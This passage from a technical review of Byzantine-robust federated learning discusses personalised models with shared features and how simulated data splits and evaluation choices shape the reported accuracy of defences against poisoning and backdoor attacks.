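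The server could protect small groups by refusing to train a model for any group that might have a Byzantine majority. With up to ten attackers, a group would need at least 21 members to rule this out. The eight unusual clients could never qualify, because their group would have only 18 members even if all ten attackers joined it. This safeguard would exclude the clients that grouping was meant to help. They could still train alone, or test the group's model on their own data and reject it if it does badly. This test would catch crude damage, but not a backdoor that affects only inputs missing from the client's data.

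### Shared features with personal heads

A neural network can be divided into layers that compute features of the input and a final layer, or head, that turns the features into a prediction. Clients that need different predictions may still benefit from the same features. In their work on representation learning, Toso and colleagues therefore share the features and keep the heads personal. In each round, a client fits its head to its own data, computes the gradient for the feature layers and sends the server a running average of these gradients. The server applies a robust rule to the clients' updates and never receives the heads.

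Suppose every input has two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, with equal variance. Client 1 wants to predict x₁ and client 2 wants to predict −x₁. The best shared linear model always predicts 0, which helps neither client. With personal heads, they can share the feature x₁, which client 1 multiplies by 1 and client 2 by −1. If the current feature mixes x₁ and x₂, the two clients fit heads of equal size and opposite sign, and their prediction errors also have opposite signs. The gradient for the feature depends on the product of head and error, so both clients send the same update. Attackers can then no longer pass off a malicious update as a result of the clients preferring different models.

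Toso and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared gradient for the features over T rounds. One part depends on the starting point and the gradient noise, and shrinks as 1/√T. The rest is of the order of

κσ² · (d_rep/(N(n − f)) + d_head/N)

where σ² is the variance of the label noise, N is the number of examples each client uses per round and d_rep is the number of parameters in the feature layers. Neither part contains a constant for lasting differences between clients, so the usual error floor of order κG² disappears.

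The bound is weaker than it looks, because d_head is defined as the larger of the head's size and d_rep. With a million feature parameters, each client would need on the order of a million examples per round, which might be enough to train the whole model alone. The theory therefore gives its strongest guarantees when clients have the least need to collaborate, although this may be an artefact of the proof.

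The result also assumes that the same features, combined with a suitable head, explain every honest client's data up to noise. Training must start close to these features, clients must draw new examples in every round, and κ must lie below a threshold that Toso and colleagues suspect may not be necessary. A hospital whose scanner requires different features would violate the central assumption of shared features, and the conflict would return in the shared layers.

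The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. In the mimic tests where a single shared model had reached 46–47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70–71% on FEMNIST, personal heads reached about 88.5% and 92.5%. The gains under ALIE were similar. With ten honest clients per round instead of 50, accuracy on FEMNIST under mimic was still close to 90%. On exam scores from 139 schools, where each school is a client, the mean squared error fell by between 3.5% and 17.7%, to about 0.63, compared with 0.88 from predicting each school's average score.

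The large gain on CIFAR-10 partly reflects an easier task. Each client held only two classes, so a personal head had to tell two kinds of image apart, while the shared model had to choose among ten. Random guessing between two classes would be right half the time. The gain was also measured against a single shared model, not against clients that trained alone. The exam scores improved much less, and they are a better guide to the benefit for real clients.

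### What separate models cost

Clients that share less pool less data. If every client's estimate has the same sampling variance, averaging over a group of eight leaves about eleven times as much variance as averaging over 90 honest clients. This loss matters most for clients with little data, such as the Swiss hospital in the heart-disease federation. A new hospital with no data of its own cannot choose a weight, fit a head or find its group, so it has to start with a model trained on other clients' data.

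Personal models are also harder to use in practice. In Ditto's main algorithm, each client has to store its personal model between rounds, which is harder for phones that take part only occasionally. Werner and colleagues' more rigorous method sends every client's model to every other client, which weakens privacy. Their cheaper version groups clients by momentum and needs only one message per client in each round, but its guarantee assumes that clients in the same group have identically distributed momentum.

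The part of the model that clients share remains open to attack. Corrupted features harm every client that uses them, and fitting a new head may not undo the damage. Li and colleagues left backdoor attacks on Ditto to future work. The server also has to choose which updates to use for the shared part, and its robust rule may still discard those from an unusual honest client. That client can adjust its own head, but the head can't use information that the shared features don't capture.

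## How far do simulated data splits shape the reported results?

Most experiments on Byzantine robustness divide the images in one public dataset, such as MNIST or CIFAR-10, among simulated clients. How researchers divide them can change a defence's accuracy under attack by 16 percentage points, even with the same images, attack and number of attackers. The result also depends on which clients attack, how many runs researchers average and when they measure accuracy.

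### How one dataset becomes many clients

One common method sorts images by label, cuts the list into blocks called shards and gives each client a few of them. McMahan and colleagues gave each client two shards of MNIST in 2017, so most clients held only one or two digits. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, note that plain averaging still reached 99% accuracy on this split, although it needed more rounds than with identically distributed data. They consider such simple partitions somewhat unrealistic. A more extreme version gives every client a single class.

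The FCJ split, named after its designers' initials, sorts the clients into one group per class. Each group receives a share b of its own class's data, and the other groups divide the rest equally. Clients in the same group therefore have the same mix of classes. With ten classes, b = 0.1 gives all clients the same mix.

Researchers can also give clients different amounts of data. Flower, a software library for federated learning, includes a method that ties a client's share of the data to the exponential of its ID number. If the shares are exactly proportional to that exponential, the largest of ten clients holds about 63% of the data, and a median weighted by share would equal that client's value.

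All label-based splits, including Dirichlet splits, vary only how much of each class a client holds. In a dataset of handwritten digits, for example, every client's sevens come from the same pool. These splits therefore leave out differences in inputs, such as handwriting, in equipment, such as hospital scanners, and in labelling, such as two doctors giving the same scan different diagnoses.

Label-based splits favour methods such as BOBA and FUSE because they satisfy the label-skew assumption behind both. Tests on these splits therefore can't show how either method would treat a hospital with an unusual scanner. Simulated clients also rarely disagree about the right label, so one large model may fit them all, and the error floor may vanish in the simulation but not in practice. A split that gives each client only one class can thus have more label skew than real data, yet be easier to fit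 with a single model.

### What α means

A Dirichlet split draws each client's class shares at random. If there are K classes and each has the parameter α, a class's share averages 1/K, and its variance between clients is

(1/K)(1 − 1/K) / (Kα + 1)

With ten classes and α = 0.1, a class's share of a client's data averages 0.1, with a variance of 0.09/2 = 0.045 and a standard deviation of 0.21. Each class has about a 62% chance of making up less than 1% of a client's data, so a typical client has almost nothing from about six of the ten classes.

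If clients differ only in their class shares, the variance between their full gradients is also, on average, 1/(Kα + 1) of what it would be if each client held one random class. Raising α from 0.1 to 10 cuts the variance about fiftyfold.

However, researchers define α differently. Hsu and colleagues divide it among the classes, so with ten equally common classes, their α = 1 gives each class a parameter of 0.1. The documentation for FLGo, another software library, uses the same definition, whereas one of Flower's Dirichlet methods takes a separate parameter for each class. The table compares the two definitions for ten classes.

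| α | Standard deviation, α for each class | Variance relative to one-class clients | Standard deviation, α divided among classes | Variance relative to one-class clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 50% | 0.29 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 9% | 0.21 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.03 | 1% | 0.09 | 9% |

Two papers that both report α = 1 may differ more than fivefold in heterogeneity. Heterogeneity also depends on the number of classes. With four classes and α = 0.5 for each, the variance in class proportions across clients is 33% of what it would be if each client held only one class. It falls to 17% with ten classes and 2% with a hundred.

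Other programs, such as the Vector Institute's partitioning code, instead take one class at a time and divide its examples among the clients. With many clients, this gives nearly the same class mixes as drawing each client's mix from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α for each class, but it also makes the clients unequal in size. With 100 clients and ten classes, the standard deviation of client size is about 95% of the average size at α = 0.1, compared with 10% at α = 10. Lowering α therefore makes both the class mixes and the client sizes more uneven, and either could explain a loss of accuracy.

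Flower's *dirichlet_partitioner* documentation describes a setting that controls whether clients with more than the average number of examples keep receiving more. According to the documentation, the original paper's code had this setting on, although the paper does not mention it. Someone who rebuilds the split from the paper alone may therefore give clients different data.

### Which data researchers have used

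*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviews the experiments behind 50 defences. The table counts the entries in its list for the most common datasets and splits, and a defence can appear more than once.

| Dataset | Defences | Data split | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | Identically distributed | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 28 | Natural | 11 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 17 | Dirichlet | 9 |
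| FEMNIST | 13 | Sorted by label into shards | 8 |
| | | FCJ groups | 6 |

The abstract says that around 30% of defences were tested only on MNIST, but the list contains six such defences, or 12%. One of the six is the bucketing method of Karimireddy and colleagues. An earlier version of the review, *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023), makes the weaker claim that for 30% of defences, most of the conclusions are based on MNIST.

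The 2025 review names six pitfalls. Two concern the data: datasets that are easy to defend, and clients that are too similar. The other four are slow training algorithms, weak attacks, small federations, and accuracy figures that hide individual clients' results. Slow algorithms and weak attacks each appeared in about 40% of the work. Only 24% tested large federations of devices, and only 4% reported results for individual clients.

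Khan and colleagues retested three defences in 2023. When 20% of clients were malicious and the server used a trimmed mean, the attack lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 96.7% on MNIST, but from 82% to 65% on FEMNIST and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10. A researcher who used only MNIST would conclude that the trimmed mean had almost solved the problem.

The training algorithm can matter as much as the dataset. In an earlier MNIST study, clients sent one gradient per round for 2,000 rounds, and an attack cut accuracy from 96% to 81%. When Khan and colleagues let clients take several local steps per round, training took 50 rounds, and the same attack cut accuracy from 98% to 96%. They attribute the smaller drop to faster training, which gives attackers less time.

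### The same images, divided differently

The clearest evidence about splits comes from an experiment on Fashion-MNIST, which Khan and colleagues divided among 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. They again used a trimmed mean. The Stat-Opt attack pushes each parameter against the direction of the honest average.

| Split | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FCJ, b = 0.1 (identical mixes) | 89% | 84% |
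| FCJ, b = 0.9 | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 88% | 80% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 86% | 59% |

The most uneven Dirichlet split is slightly easier than the most uneven FCJ split without an attack, but 16 points harder under attack. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the greater heterogeneity of the Dirichlet clients, whose scattered updates make attackers harder to detect.

The class shares alone do not support that explanation. Under the FCJ split at b = 0.9, their variance across clients is about 79% of what it would be if each client held only one class. Under the Dirichlet split, it is about 50% if the code uses α to divide each class among clients, which seems likely because client sizes varied widely, as they do under that method. But the FCJ split also gives every client about nine others with the same mix of classes, so unusual clients come in groups, and it makes clients nearly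 equal in size. The experiment shows that a single measure of heterogeneity cannot predict how well a defence will work, but it does not show which of these differences protects the trimmed mean.

### Do natural splits reverse the results?

In a natural split, each client's data come from one real source. FEMNIST contains 62 kinds of character from 3,400 writers. StackOverflow contains about 136 million pieces of text from 342,477 users of a programming forum. FLamby collects seven medical datasets, each from two to six institutions. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2020) added photographs of species and landmarks, divided by user.

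The closest case to a reversal is FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its past ones and removes clients that repeatedly deviate from the prediction. Khan and colleagues added slight noise to the images or labels and measured how many attackers FLDetector missed, then designed an attack that stays close to its predictions. The table gives this attack's results when 20% of clients are malicious and take several local steps.

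| Dataset | Split | Attackers missed, standard attack | Attackers missed, designed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Simulated | 0% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Simulated | 0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated | Not tested | 67% |
| FEMNIST | Natural | 100% | 100% |

Against the standard attack, FLDetector detected attackers perfectly on the simulated splits but was useless on the natural split, FEMNIST. The natural split may not be the cause, because FEMNIST also has more classes than MNIST and was tested with 300 clients instead of 100. Against the designed attack, FLDetector did just as badly on the simulated MNIST and Fashion-MNIST splits. It caught the most attackers on CIFAR-10, the hardest of the three simulated tasks, so detection is not always easier on easier datasets.

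The results of FedRecover, which repairs a poisoned model by estimating what honest clients would have sent, also depended on the data. After an attack on MNIST, it restored accuracy from 80% to 91%, close to the original 92%. It ended 11 points short on FEMNIST and 19 points short on CIFAR-10. In one comparison with the same number of real client updates allowed for both methods, FedRecover reached about 76%, while retraining without the attackers reached about 80%.

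On StackOverflow, Stat-Opt did not affect plain averaging when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious. Khan and colleagues argue that larger shares are unrealistic, because 20% would mean controlling more than 60,000 devices. Plain averaging is still unsafe against stronger attacks. The server sampled 50 clients per round, so with 2% malicious, about 64% of rounds would include at least one attacker.

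Benchmark suites run many attacks and defences under the same conditions, which makes comparisons fairer but does not make the data more realistic. Blades, a suite for Byzantine attacks and defences, includes a Dirichlet splitter that uses α = 1 by default. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* also describes its partitions as synthetic. FLamby supplies natural partitions but no Byzantine attacks. Shared code can also expose mistakes, as in *BackFed* (2026), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, which reports that bugs in the official code of several attacks had inflated their success.

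### Mixed differences between clients

Real clients also differ in computing power and network quality. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated a "practical" setting where clients had uneven class shares, slower devices trained for fewer steps, and poor connections dropped some updates. The server chose 10 of 100 clients at random each round, and between 1% and 10% of clients were malicious.

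Several backdoor attacks that had looked strong on almost every dataset under ideal conditions became unstable or worked only on some datasets. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, one attack remained effective while three others had little effect. Several attacks still succeeded on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, one attack worked well at a particular share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share, which would alert the operator.

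The study changed how often attackers could take part as well as how much the clients' data differed. With ten malicious clients among 100, about a third of rounds contain no attackers, whereas earlier studies often included attackers in every round. The results therefore do not show how much of the change came from heterogeneity. The heterogeneity is also simulated, and the published results cover only backdoors against plain averaging, so they do not show whether robust rules treat unusual clients fairly. The results still matter in practice because only three of the 14 federated platforms in the researchers' survey list a robust aggregation rule.

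### Choices that tilt a comparison

Accuracy figures are not comparable between experiments that turn existing clients Byzantine and experiments that add Byzantine clients. Suppose ten clients each hold a different digit. If one turns Byzantine, no honest client has its digit, so accuracy cannot exceed about 90%, however good the defence is. In the breakdown experiment of Allouah and colleagues, the attackers were additional clients, so no digit disappeared.

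The results also depend on which clients attack. Malkani tried every pair of attackers on the skin images from six hospitals. The size-weighted median lost 20.6 points to the attack itself when the pair included the largest hospital, and nothing when it did not. Testing only one random pair could therefore make the same rule look either broken or invulnerable.

When a federation has few clients, a random split can leave a class almost absent from all the honest clients' data. With α = 0.1 for each of ten classes and seven honest clients, about 30% of splits leave at least one class making up less than 1% of every honest client's data. Repeating the training on the same split would not reveal this, so each run needs a new split. Some results also vary too much for a few runs to give a reliable average. In one test mentioned earlier, accuracy had a standard deviation of 35 points between runs,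 so the average of five runs would have a standard error of about 16 points.

A defence's apparent advantage depends partly on how well the baseline is tuned. In experiments with no malicious clients, Hsu and colleagues found that with few clients per round, plain averaging fell to around 35% accuracy on their most uneven CIFAR-10 splits, while adding momentum at the server kept it above 75%. A new defence that includes momentum could therefore look far better than averaging for reasons unrelated to attackers. Real hospital data pose the same problem. At FLamby's published learning rate for the breast-cancer data, half of Malkani's 20 attack-free runs collapsed on validation data, and he had to lower the rate before he could compare defences.

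Several experiments described earlier report peak accuracy, which overstates performance even when the model is stable. If accuracy fluctuates around 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 100 independent measurements would be about 67.5%. Hsu and colleagues found that training fluctuates more when clients are less alike, so reporting the peak probably inflates results most in the most heterogeneous tests. Chen, Zhao and colleagues recommend averaging accuracy over the last 10% of rounds and also reporting the variation.

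Overall accuracy can even make a weaker result look stronger. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the images from nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and attacked a trimmed mean. Overall accuracy was 48%, compared with 43% on the balanced data, so the model seemed more robust. But the common class had hidden the damage to the rare ones, and accuracy on the unbalanced data was only 27% when averaged equally over the classes.

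### What a convincing test would report

A convincing test would report each client's size and class counts, the exact rule for drawing them, and estimates of G² and B² at several points in training. Unlike α, these estimates do not depend on which code made the split.

A controlled experiment would use at least one natural split and a shuffled copy of it. In the copy, each FEMNIST client would keep the same number of examples of every character, but its images would be drawn at random from all writers. Each client's class shares would then be the same in both versions, so any difference in a defence's accuracy would come from handwriting. None of the experiments above includes this control, so it is still unclear how much of the gap between simulated and natural data comes from the split itself.

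For each defence, the researchers would also report accuracy when no client attacks, when the attackers' clients are absent, and under attack. The attacks would include one that copies an honest client and one designed against that defence. The researchers would vary the true number of attackers while keeping the server's tolerance fixed. They would average every figure over the final rounds and several new splits, and report it next to the lowest accuracy among honest clients.
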